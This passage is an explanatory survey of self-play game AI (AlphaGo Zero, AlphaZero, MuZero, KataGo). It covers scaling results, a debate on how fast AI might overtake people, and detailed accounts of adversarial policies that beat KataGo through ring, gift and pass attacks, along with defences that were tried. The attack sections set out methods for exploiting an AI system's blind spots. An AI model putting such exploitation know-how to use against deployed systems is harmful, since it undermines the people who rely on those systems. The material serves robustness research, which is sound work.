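More search per move makes the expert stronger but does not always improve training. With a fixed budget of evaluations, a longer search produces better training examples but fewer of them. On a 9 × 9 Go board, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that AlphaZero learned most efficiently with about 8 simulations per move, the best of six settings from 2 to 64. This result may not carry over to the full board.

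### Where the rules define success

The rules supply the legal moves throughout play and search. They also tell the system what counts as winning, and they do so at four points:

1. **Finished lines inside the search.** When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program scores the board by the rules and uses that result in place of the network's estimate. A game ends when both players pass or after 722 moves.
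2. **The value target.** The winner z of a self-play game becomes the training target for v at every position in that game.
3. **The test for a new network.** Each candidate plays 400 games against the current best network, with search on both sides. It takes over self-play only if it wins more than 55%. Two equal players would produce such a score by luck about 2% of the time.
4. **The search settings.** Before the first run, Silver and colleagues chose settings that maximized performance in self-play, using a network from a preliminary run. They tuned the settings again before the 40-day run.

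The first three apply again and again during training. The fourth shapes the system beforehand and cannot correct an error that appears later.

At the start, the network's estimates are arbitrary, so all the information about winning has to come from finished games. Tian and colleagues expected the program to learn the endgame first, with knowledge of winning then spreading backwards through the game. A search near the end of a game can reach real results, and once the network has learned from those, searches from slightly earlier positions can use what it learned. Their measurements only weakly supported this idea. Moves 1 to 60 did improve later than the rest, but the researchers attributed the delay to early overfitting, and moves 61 to 120 improved almost exactly as fast as moves 121 to 180.

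The system does not need the 55% test. AlphaZero dropped it and trained on games from the latest network, whether or not that network was better than the one before. Tian and colleagues trained small networks for 12 hours with each method, and the AlphaZero version won 100–0. They attribute this to faster training, since self-play no longer has to wait for test results. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero also beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. Neither team removed the scoring of finished games from the search or the value target, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether a network that had already learned to aim at winning would have kept doing so without that scoring.

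A difference in scoring rules may also affect the 55% test. Training used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which counts every stone left on the board as alive. Evaluation used Chinese rules, under which players normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them. If "evaluation" includes the 400-game tests, as seems likely, networks were trained under one scoring method and selected under another. The two methods nearly always give the same winner once the players have settled the position, but they can differ if a player passes too early.

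Neither z nor the 55% test depends on the winning margin, so training did not reward AlphaGo Zero for winning by more. In the first 20 games of the match against AlphaGo Lee, 16 ended in resignation, and AlphaGo Zero won the other four by half a point or a point and a half.

### When the program resigns

AlphaGo Zero resigns when its value estimates for the current position and for the best available move both fall below a threshold. When a self-play game ends in resignation, these learned estimates decide the winner instead of the rules, and the result becomes z for every position in the game.

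The value estimate then helps produce its own training target. If v is too pessimistic about a certain kind of position, the program resigns there, records a loss, and trains v to predict losses in similar positions. Next time it may resign even sooner, and nothing in the recorded games would reveal the mistake.

Tian and colleagues saw the beginnings of this problem. Early in training, their network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned prematurely and the stored games became less varied. They warned that this could turn into a feedback loop. Their system corrected the imbalance by training on equal numbers of Black and White wins, and the value predictions then recovered. This remedy relied on knowing that a good set of training games should contain plenty of wins for both colors.

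Silver and colleagues checked for mistaken resignations more directly by having the program play 10% of games to the end, about 2,500 in each batch. A resigned game doesn't show how it would have ended, so the only way to find these mistakes is to play some of those games out.

The check can miss mistakes because the same network plays both sides. If a move that neither side considers could save the losing player, the game will probably still end in the expected loss, and the program will count the resignation as correct. The rules can correct the estimate only in positions that the program reaches in its own play, and later Go programs turned out to have serious weaknesses in other positions.

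## How far the growth extends: AlphaZero, MuZero and games where training stalls

Go suits this kind of training unusually well. The rules are the same across the whole board, stones act mainly on their neighbors, and every game has a winner. Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) suit it less well. Pawns move only forward, a queen can cross the board in one move, and many games end in a draw. In shogi, players can also put captured pieces back on the board as their own. If the loop had worked only because Go is so regular, it should have done poorly at chess and shogi.

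### One algorithm for three games

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a simplified AlphaGo Zero. Its designers dropped the 55% promotion test and stopped using rotations and reflections, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight training examples from every position. They also used the same search settings for every game, except for the amount of random noise, which they adjusted to the usual number of legal moves.

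AlphaZero was still given the rules of each game, and its search uses them as AlphaGo Zero's did. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the chess network's input also includes castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress, because these affect which moves are legal or when a game is drawn.

Because some games can end in a draw, AlphaZero's designers had to choose how much a draw was worth. AlphaGo Zero estimated its probability of winning, but AlphaZero estimated the expected result, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. On that scale, a certain draw is worth as much as an even gamble between winning and losing. A human player who needs a win in the last round of a tournament would prefer the gamble. The program could not have learned from self-play which preference its designers wanted.

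A separate network learned each game, starting from random weights. Each trained program then played 100 games against the leading program for its game, at one minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training time before overtaking the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 4 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | Under 2 hours |

With draws counted as half a win, these scores correspond to leads of about 100 Elo in chess and 400 in shogi. The training times reflect the hardware as much as the learning, because 5,000 of Google's TPU chips were producing games in parallel, and the chess program played 44 million games in nine hours. The matches also compared whole systems on different machines, with AlphaZero on four TPUs and its opponents on 64 processor threads.

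AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. DeepMind's researchers suggest that AlphaZero's type of search helped it. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which assumes the best reply at every turn and carries the evaluation of a single position back to the root, so one badly wrong evaluation can decide the move. MCTS averages over many positions, so a network's errors tend to cancel out. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, but the results leave little doubt that the loop also works well in games other than Go.

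### MuZero: a search without the rules

AlphaZero could try out moves in a perfect copy of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed that copy from the search. Their system, MuZero, learns three functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

The function h turns the positions or screens seen so far, o₁ to o_t, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The function g takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The function f predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a real position. The program looks three moves ahead by applying g three times, without using the game itself.

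During training, MuZero starts from a recorded position, applies g to the next five actions that the program really took, and compares its predictions with the record:

l = Σ_k [ l^r(u, r^k) + l^v(z, v^k) + l^p(π, p^k) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the reward from the game, z is the value target and π is the search's policy, each taken k steps later. The loss only requires the hidden state to contain whatever helps to predict rewards, values and good moves, so the hidden state doesn't have to describe the board.

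AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognize the end of a game. MuZero's learned model replaced the rules for all three tasks. MuZero's search can therefore consider illegal moves or continue after checkmate, although the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in real games. The network is also trained to keep predicting the same result when the search runs past the end of a game.

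Schrittwieser and colleagues' description of MuZero as playing without any knowledge of the rules applies only to its search. The program still relied on the real game to determine which moves were legal in the current position, what happened after its move, and who won or how many points it scored.

The rules of the game defined success at four points in AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero dropped two of them, the promotion test and the tuning of search settings for each game. MuZero dropped a third by using its own value estimate throughout the search, even for finished lines, which AlphaZero scored by the rules. The remaining point was the value target, which was the recorded result of a real game. MuZero still matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, so an outside result at that one point was enough to reach this level of play. No version of the experiment removed that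 point too.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games, where even the value target is partly the program's own opinion. A game can last half an hour, so the target adds up the next ten rewards and then uses the search's estimate ν for the rest:

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν

With γ = 0.997, the estimate has a weight of 97%. If the program scores no points in those ten steps, the target consists entirely of its own later estimate. Real points correct that estimate only gradually, as their effect spreads back through earlier positions.

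This was still enough in most of the games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, MuZero's median was 2,041%, and it beat the previous best system, R2D2, in 42 of the 57 games. But the median doesn't show that MuZero failed completely in some games. It scored 0 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human scored 4,753, 0 in *Pitfall*, where the human scored 6,464, and 0.4 in *Venture*, where the human scored 1,188.

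*Montezuma's Revenge* gives its first points only after a long and precise series of moves. A program that never completes the series gets no reward whatever it does, so its value estimates can't help the search choose between actions. This probably explains the failure, though Schrittwieser and colleagues did not investigate it. R2D2 scored about 2,000 in both *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Venture*, so a learning program can score points in these games. The Atari results show that an objective can be correct and present in every round of training without providing a signal that the program can use to improve.

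### How much of the growth comes from search

In Go, MuZero played better with longer searches. It had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, yet at up to ten seconds per move its learned model worked as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the network played well even without search. Search still helped during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action without search, the program learned *Ms. Pac-Man* more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

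Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, examined separately the different ways search helps MuZero. Their team included Anthony, who had introduced expert iteration. They used eight tasks, including 9 × 9 Go, Atari games, a box-pushing puzzle and controlling simulated bodies, and scored each result on a scale from 0% (an untrained network) to 100% (full MuZero).

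A version that never looked more than one step ahead reached a median of 46.7%. Using the deep search only to produce the policy targets raised the median to 68.5%. Using it only to choose moves during training, while the targets still came from one step of lookahead, raised the median to 66.7%. The last result is surprising because the network in that version never learned to imitate the deep search. It improved because better moves took it to more useful situations. So a strong expert helps an apprentice both by labelling positions and by choosing which positions the apprentice learns from.

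Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning helps most during learning, and that looking only two steps ahead does surprisingly well even in Go. However, they used a small Go board, and full MuZero won 72% of its games against an opponent at strong amateur level. On the full-size board, search during play added over 2,000 Elo to AlphaGo Zero's rating.

A more radical test drops tree search from training altogether. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a network that predicts only values. For each position s, the training target is

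y(s) = max_a [ R(s,a) − γV(s′) ]

where s′ is the position after move a and R is the result if that move ends the game. The minus sign is there because V takes the view of the player to move, who in s′ is the opponent. Suppose three moves lead to positions that the network rates at 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 for the opponent. With γ = 1, they are worth −0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 to the player choosing, so the target is 0.2. The program plays the best-looking move 70% of the time and a random one otherwise. Each round can carry knowledge of the final result one move further back from the end of the game.

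Boige and colleagues compared this method with their own version of AlphaZero on Connect Four and 7 × 7 Hex, where solvers can give the true value of any position. The simpler method learned more accurate values in both games. With one move of lookahead, it was slightly weaker than AlphaZero with 512 simulations in Connect Four, averaging −0.09 per game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In Hex it was stronger, averaging 0.38, which means it won about 69% of games. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, while AlphaZero used 512.

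This is hard to reconcile with the earlier Hex experiments, in which a slightly weaker expert played much better than its apprentices. One possible reason is that the two methods use different value targets. AlphaZero learns from the results of whole games, which include exploratory moves and later mistakes. One such move can change the result recorded for every earlier position. A target based on the best reply avoids some of that noise.

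The simpler method still fits the pattern of amplification and distillation, because comparing every legal move takes more computation than a single pass, and the network then learns to reproduce the answer. The rules still supply each next position and the final result. The experiment undermines the idea that the expert has to be a deep search, at least in small games. On Othello and 9 × 9 Go, the one-move player remained weaker than MiniZero, an AlphaZero program using 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero became stronger when its search used the simpler method's value estimates instead of its own. Boige and colleagues did not test chess or full-sized Go, and they suggest that search may matter more for choosing moves than for learning values.

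### Strength as a function of computation

In his Hex experiments, Jones expected search to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions a player might meet.

Jones also found that the computation needed to train a Hex player follows directly from the size of the board and the desired strength. Strength rose smoothly with computation, though before the project he had not known whether it would jump suddenly at some level. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarizes the result as Elo rising in proportion to the logarithm of training computation, at the same rate on every board size. Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, and could calculate in advance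 the best network size for a given computing budget.

The relationship becomes a power law if we measure strength by odds. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength γ, and A beats B with probability γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B). The Elo rating is 400·log₁₀γ plus a constant, so when Elo grows with the logarithm of computation C, γ grows as a power of C. Jones offers a simple model of what might be happening in Hex, in which each player has a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, and whoever picks the better strategy wins. A player with twice its opponent's computation would then have the best strategy two times out of three, a lead of about 120 Elo.

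The effect of search length on playing strength is predictable too. Jones trained networks with a fixed 64 nodes per search, then varied the length of the search. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to part of those results, and the curve accurately predicted the rest. Developers of a board-game program can therefore plan how strong it will become before paying for the training. This predictability is better evidence for the capability claim than a single famous match. Jones cautions that the results may be this smooth only because Hex has simple rules.

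### Strong play without perfect play

Connect Four is small enough for a solver to find the best move in every position. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used Connect Four and the game Chomp to test how close AlphaZero comes to perfect play.

Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns choosing a square and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned square in the top-left corner loses. Chomp is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves from any position, unlike chess, where each player has their own pieces.

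In theory, a single number determines who wins from any position in an impartial game under perfect play. The Grundy number g(s) is the smallest non-negative whole number that is missing from the Grundy numbers of the positions one move away. The player to move is losing exactly when g(s) = 0, so the way to win is to leave the opponent such a position every turn. In Chomp, the poisoned square alone has g = 0. Adding one square next to it gives g = 1, because the only sensible move leads to 0. An L of three squares, with the poison at its corner, can lead only to positions with g = 1, so it has g = 0 and the player to move loses. On a 2 × 2 board, the first player wins by taking the square diagonally opposite the poison, which leaves that L.

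Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero on several Chomp boards. In sample games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, it made a correct move every time it had a winning position. On 9 × 10 and 10 × 11 boards, its first move was a mistake. The shape of the board probably explains much of this difference. On any square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other line. This simple strategy doesn't work when the board has an extra column.

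They also trained a version with an extra loss term that pushed the network's policy towards a solver's best moves. The search and the value targets stayed the same. The table shows the share of moves that agreed with the solver, in complete self-play games and in positions reached by random moves.

| Game | AlphaZero, full games | With solver's help, full games | AlphaZero, random positions | With solver's help, random positions |
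|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Chomp 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 40.0% | 82.9% |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 58.9% | 76.8% |

Ordinary AlphaZero played no perfect games in 180 attempts across the three games. With the solver's help, it played all 60 games on the 10 × 11 board perfectly, but it still chose badly in about one in six random positions, because a player that always makes correct moves gets little practice in the positions that follow mistakes.

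Kong and colleagues call ordinary AlphaZero's play strong, but their measurements compare it with a solver, not with other players. In Connect Four, the solver scores quick wins above slow ones, while AlphaZero's objective doesn't reward faster wins, so some of the moves on which they disagree may still have been winning. Other moves did turn won positions into drawn or lost ones.

The way AlphaZero learns values helps explain how such mistakes survive. The rules determine the winner of each game correctly, but both players are imperfect copies of the same program. If one side reaches a lost position and still wins because the other fails to take advantage, the program trains its value estimate to rate that position more highly. In Kong and colleagues' Connect Four games, the player to move won from 14.4% of the positions that were lost according to the solver. The value estimate therefore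 reflects results against the current opponent, which can differ from results against a perfect one.

Some games also give a network very little to generalize from. In Nim, another impartial game, players take any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move is losing if, when the heap sizes are written in binary, every column contains an even number of 1s. Heaps of 1, 4 and 5 (001, 100 and 101) are therefore lost for that player, while heaps of 2, 4 and 5 are won. Adding or removing one counter turns any lost position into a won one, so positions that look almost identical have opposite values. A network that gives similar positions similar values will do little better than guess, and a search that cannot reach the end of the game averages those guesses.

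Zhou and Riis argued in 2022 that AlphaZero-style programs may become "champions" at such games without becoming "experts", because self-play does not easily reveal a pattern that depends on the whole board. Riis later proposed giving the network several recent positions at once, so that its input included changes in the heaps. Kong and colleagues tried this in Chomp, where one move can remove a large block of squares, but agreement with the solver did not improve. Ordinary AlphaZero played Chomp consistently well only once few squares remained. This is consistent with search finding the right move only when it can reach the end of the game.

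These experiments do not establish a general limit. Kong and colleagues used three training runs per setting, tested only the final networks, and did not vary the amount of search. Jones's best Hex players had matched a perfect program on a 9 × 9 board. But in Chomp and Connect Four, a flat training curve did not mean that the player had found the best moves.

### What a fast rise in Go says about AI progress

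AlphaGo Zero also became evidence in an older argument about how quickly AI might overtake people. Yudkowsky had long expected a sudden rise, driven by a few general insights and possibly by an AI that improves itself. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that progress would be gradual and widely shared, because useful systems need many specialized parts and much accumulated knowledge.

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's position. DeepMind had discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and got a better player. A single laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else with a system simpler than its predecessors. Within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such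 a fast rise. He also granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. He said that anyone who expected progress in the real world to be slower for that reason should state the assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson's argument rests on culture. When Yudkowsky cited the advantage of human brains over chimpanzee brains as an example of what better design can do, Hanson replied that it looked to him like a one-time gain, which came when humans became able to accumulate knowledge and pass it on. If he is right, a program's success at one game without human knowledge is little evidence of how soon a program could do without that knowledge everywhere.

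AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with almost no adjustment to its algorithm, and its successor, MuZero, also learned dozens of video games. This counts against the idea that every domain needs its own specialized parts. But DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each board game, so nothing the chess network learned helped the shogi network. Each network also needed millions of practice games, with either exact rules or a working simulator.

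Christiano's objection is more about economics than algorithms. Go was not a competitive industry, and few people stood to gain much from a slightly better Go program. When a field is worth a lot of money, he expects many people to be working on it already and to find most improvements in small steps, which leaves less room for a sudden jump.

He and Yudkowsky tested this idea in November 2021 on EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that had just learned Atari games from 100,000 frames. It scored about 2.7 times as high as the best earlier method with the same amount of data. One of its main changes to MuZero was training the function g to predict the hidden state that h would compute from the next real screen. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step, whereas MuZero had only a reward, a value and a policy.

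Yudkowsky at first took the result as a direct refutation of Christiano's view, since he thought MuZero's line of work was among the closest to general AI and DeepMind had invested heavily in it. Christiano answered that few people had been working on learning Atari from so little data, and that MuZero had not been the best method for it. He found plausible an estimate that MuZero would have needed about four times as much data to do as well, and a fourfold gain in a year did not astonish him in such a small field. He thought anything close to transformative AI would have at least a thousand times as much effort behind it.

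Christiano agreed that his view depends on the decisive advances coming from a crowded field. Yudkowsky thought they might come from a neglected one, as EfficientZero had. AlphaGo Zero cannot settle that disagreement, because both views allow for large jumps in a field as small as computer Go.

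## KataGo and the errors that self-play did not correct

KataGo is a free, open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019. It learns by the same loop as AlphaGo Zero. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu reports that KataGo overtook Tian and colleagues' final model after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Their system needed thousands of processors for two weeks.

Wu gave KataGo more help than AlphaGo Zero had. The network's input includes hand-coded information about ladders and about liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The network also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, which speeds up training but isn't used directly to choose moves. KataGo's objective is the same as AlphaGo Zero's, except that it also gives some weight to the size of the win. By 2022 KataGo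 had trained on 57 million games against itself, about twice as many as AlphaGo Zero's longer run, and it was the strongest Go program available to the public.

KataGo still had serious weaknesses after all those games of self-play. It was far from a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit, although an idealized form of self-play converges on one in theory.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

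In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. The training loop was almost the same as KataGo's, but the adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played a weak early version of KataGo, then stronger versions, then KataGo with longer searches, advancing whenever it won often enough. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and during games it could only place stones or pass.

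After about a million games, the adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, far more search than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. That is a lead of about 620 Elo points. Yet a Go novice on the team beat the adversary comfortably, and after more than 2,300 online games against the public, its rank settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. KataGo beats champions, the adversary beats KataGo, and beginners beat the adversary. A single rating cannot represent this cycle, and KataGo's rating did not reveal it.

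Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and a later estimate is 10%. The adversary learned from the same rule for winning as KataGo, but it found the weakness because it faced a different opponent.

### A ring of stones

The adversary wins with one main trick. It places a small, apparently dead group of stones inside an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that connect into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring, often just by capturing the stones inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the ring's last liberty and captures it.

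In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved itself with simple moves that someone with a few months' experience might have found. In a typical loss, its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

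Wu suspects that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from each stone to its neighbors. In a ring, that information can travel around and return to its starting point, so the network may count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues made pairs of boards that differed by a stone or two, with the ring complete on one board and broken on the other. The change didn't affect the winner, the best moves or the safety of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This is strong evidence that the ring itself causes the error, though it doesn't show that the network is double counting.

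The rules would have scored every lost ring correctly, but rings are rare in self-play. Wu says this in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 blog post about this research, and adds that KataGo's skill at ordinary capturing fights does not carry over to rings well enough.

KataGo may have lost some protection against the adversary as it grew stronger. Partway through its training, the adversary began to lose more often to a very early version of KataGo while beating later versions consistently. The team's expert noticed that the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save the threatened group. Self-play does little to preserve such a habit, because those moves rarely matter when a program plays a copy of itself.

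### Why more search was not enough

The adversary's win rate fell to 82% when KataGo used a million simulations per move and to 72% at ten million, a search that takes over an hour on a good home computer. Each figure comes from 50 games, so the true rate at ten million could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even at 58%, the adversary would win more than half its games against KataGo, although beginners can beat it.

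A program that searches longer might lose less often just because it makes fewer rings. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one. To test KataGo's judgement separately from this avoidance, their expert found the last position in each of ten lost games from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with its original 1,600 simulations, but a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

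Those games came from an adversary that had not yet trained against long searches. After that training, its traps were deeper, and the average number of moves between the decisive mistake and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. The team then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move. Given a billion simulations, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

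If the network rates the ring as safe throughout a line of play, looking six moves ahead gives the same wrong answer as looking one move ahead. Search gains new information only from lines that get close to the capture, which limits AlexMennen's claim that search corrects wrong values.

Other programs have the same weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against Tian and colleagues' program. Even the best human players almost never beat either program. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the KGS server, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

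### Three defences

Wu began defending KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-picked ring positions. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 400 test games against the new network when KataGo searched before moving. But after further training against the defended program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

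Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against this defence and two others. KataGo's December 2023 network still lost to ring attacks, and also to a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Normally it could capture one stone in return, but the adversary arranges the board so that this would break the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The ring adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which won 75% of games against the May 2024 network.

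For their second defence, they trained the network and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the network played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved network. With a modest amount of search, each network learned to beat the adversaries it had met, but new ones could still beat the final network. One of these builds its ring in an unusual way. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, explains that this adversary leads the program to link its stones by "bamboo joints", a shape that is strong in normal games. The defence also weakened the network, which lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it had started from.

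For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network that Go programs generally use, which builds up a picture of the board from small neighboring patches. They used self-play to train, from scratch, a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players when it used 32,768 simulations per move, but it also lost to ring attacks.

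The table shows how often the new adversaries won, by the number of simulations per move that the defended program used. A dash means the team's main results include no figure.

| Defended program | Attack | 512 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
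| After nine rounds | Ring with bamboo joints | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% |

One encouraging result reported in *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's main web page, is that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending. A full defence may be possible with enough varied attacks to train on.

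The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the weakness, though Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might avoid it. They suspect self-play, in which a program's only opponent has the same strength and judges positions the same way. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better. The experiments did not include the larger, stronger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024, so the results do not show how vulnerable KataGo is in 2026.

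### Winning by passing

Wang and colleagues found a simpler attack before the ring attack. The adversary secures one corner, scatters a few stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controls, and passes. KataGo passes too, and the game ends. After training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the raw network.

The scattered stones would not survive if play continued, and two human players would agree to remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues used a version of Tromp-Taylor scoring that removes only stones an algorithm can prove dead. The scattered stones stay on the board, and an empty area that touches both colors counts for neither player. A few scattered stones therefore remove most of KataGo's territory from the count, and the corner is enough to win.

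Some people objected that KataGo was only playing as a human would, and so had lost on a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its options for human-style play. KataGo had trained under randomly varied rules, with the current rules given to the network as input, and this scoring method was the most common. In a sample of 250 games, the network's estimate of KataGo's chance of winning was always above 99.5% after KataGo's last move, and it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. KataGo won 1.2% of those games. In the rest, the adversary's next pass ended the game, and KataGo lost by 86 points on average.

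The two sides use different standards for winning. KataGo made a terrible mistake under the scoring rule, but it was winning easily by the standard that most Go players share. The scoring rule is an attempt to put that shared standard into code, but in these games it gives a different result. More training under the rule would not reveal the difference, because training treats the rule's result as correct. A program that played perfectly by this rule would stop passing too early, but it would also win by leaving stray stones in the territory of any opponent who passed too early.

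Tseng and colleagues had a similar problem while training the gift adversary. To keep games short, they stopped each one after about 900 moves and scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to drag out fights, and 59% of games reached the limit. The researchers worried that it could be ahead at the limit in a game it would lose if play continued. They began counting such games as losses, which reduced the share of games reaching the limit to 22%. Making the penalty worse than for any ordinary loss reduced that share to zero.

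Search protects KataGo from the pass attack much better than from the ring attack. Two consecutive passes end the game, so even a short search can reach a finished position and score it by the rules. With 32 simulations per move, KataGo was no longer vulnerable to the pass attack.

Wang and colleagues wrote a patch for KataGo's raw network that forbids it from passing while it still has legal moves outside its secure territory. The pass adversary then lost every game, and the team discovered the ring attack by training a new adversary against the patched program. The patch also created a weakness in positions called seki, where whoever moves first in a disputed area loses stones there, so passing can be the right choice. The patched program had to move, and another adversary learned to exploit this.

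### A gap in skill or a wrong stand-in for winning

The ring attack's success has two possible explanations. KataGo may be aiming to win but misjudging an unfamiliar position. Or its value estimate may have learned a stand-in for winning, such as "large connected groups are safe", which agrees with winning throughout self-play but fails in positions that self-play never reaches. That would resemble CoinRun, where moving right led to the coin until the experimenters moved the coin.

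KataGo's design makes it hard to tell whether an error reflects a lack of skill or a wrong goal. The search favors moves that raise the value estimate, which is a prediction of who will win, so an error in that estimate is both a mistaken belief and a misdirected aim. The two explanations predict different behavior when the program gets better information. If KataGo only lacks skill, it should change its move once the search finds the coming capture, but if it pursues connected groups for their own sake, it should keep protecting them even when that loses the game.

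On this test, the evidence favors a gap in skill. KataGo's estimate drops sharply when the capture is close, and a longer search found a winning move in eight of the ten test positions. KataGo also misplays positions that don't involve rings. Wang and colleagues built a board on which Black can always win by connecting two groups whenever White threatens to separate them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. The researchers say this happens because Black has to follow the plan for many moves without a mistake.

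A gap in skill would explain the paired boards as well as the other reading does. Recoloring or moving a stone or two changed KataGo's estimate but not the real result, but any misjudgement has to be triggered by something on the board. The failed defences are evidence against one simple stand-in, such as a single wrong rule about rings. Training on many counterexamples should have corrected such a rule, but each round mostly fixed the variants it covered. That fits Wu's description of ring positions as an enormous family of different fights, with flaws in many of them.

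The gift attack is a better candidate for a wrong stand-in. KataGo's network takes the rules as input, yet when Wu changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions did not change, even though the rule decides the result. His best guess is that the network overgeneralized, because the rule almost never matters and similar shapes are usually harmless. In these positions, the value estimate tracks success in a slightly different game where the gift does no harm. Search corrects this fairly easily, since the trap is only two or three moves deep and the search applies the real rule.

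KataGo's predictions of who will own each point could provide a similar test for rings. If they show the ring's stones being captured while the estimated chance of winning stays high, the network has the relevant information but its estimate doesn't reflect it, which would suggest a wrong stand-in. If they show the ring surviving, the network is wrong about what will happen on the board, and a gap in skill is enough to explain the mistake.

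## Changing the objective or the environment

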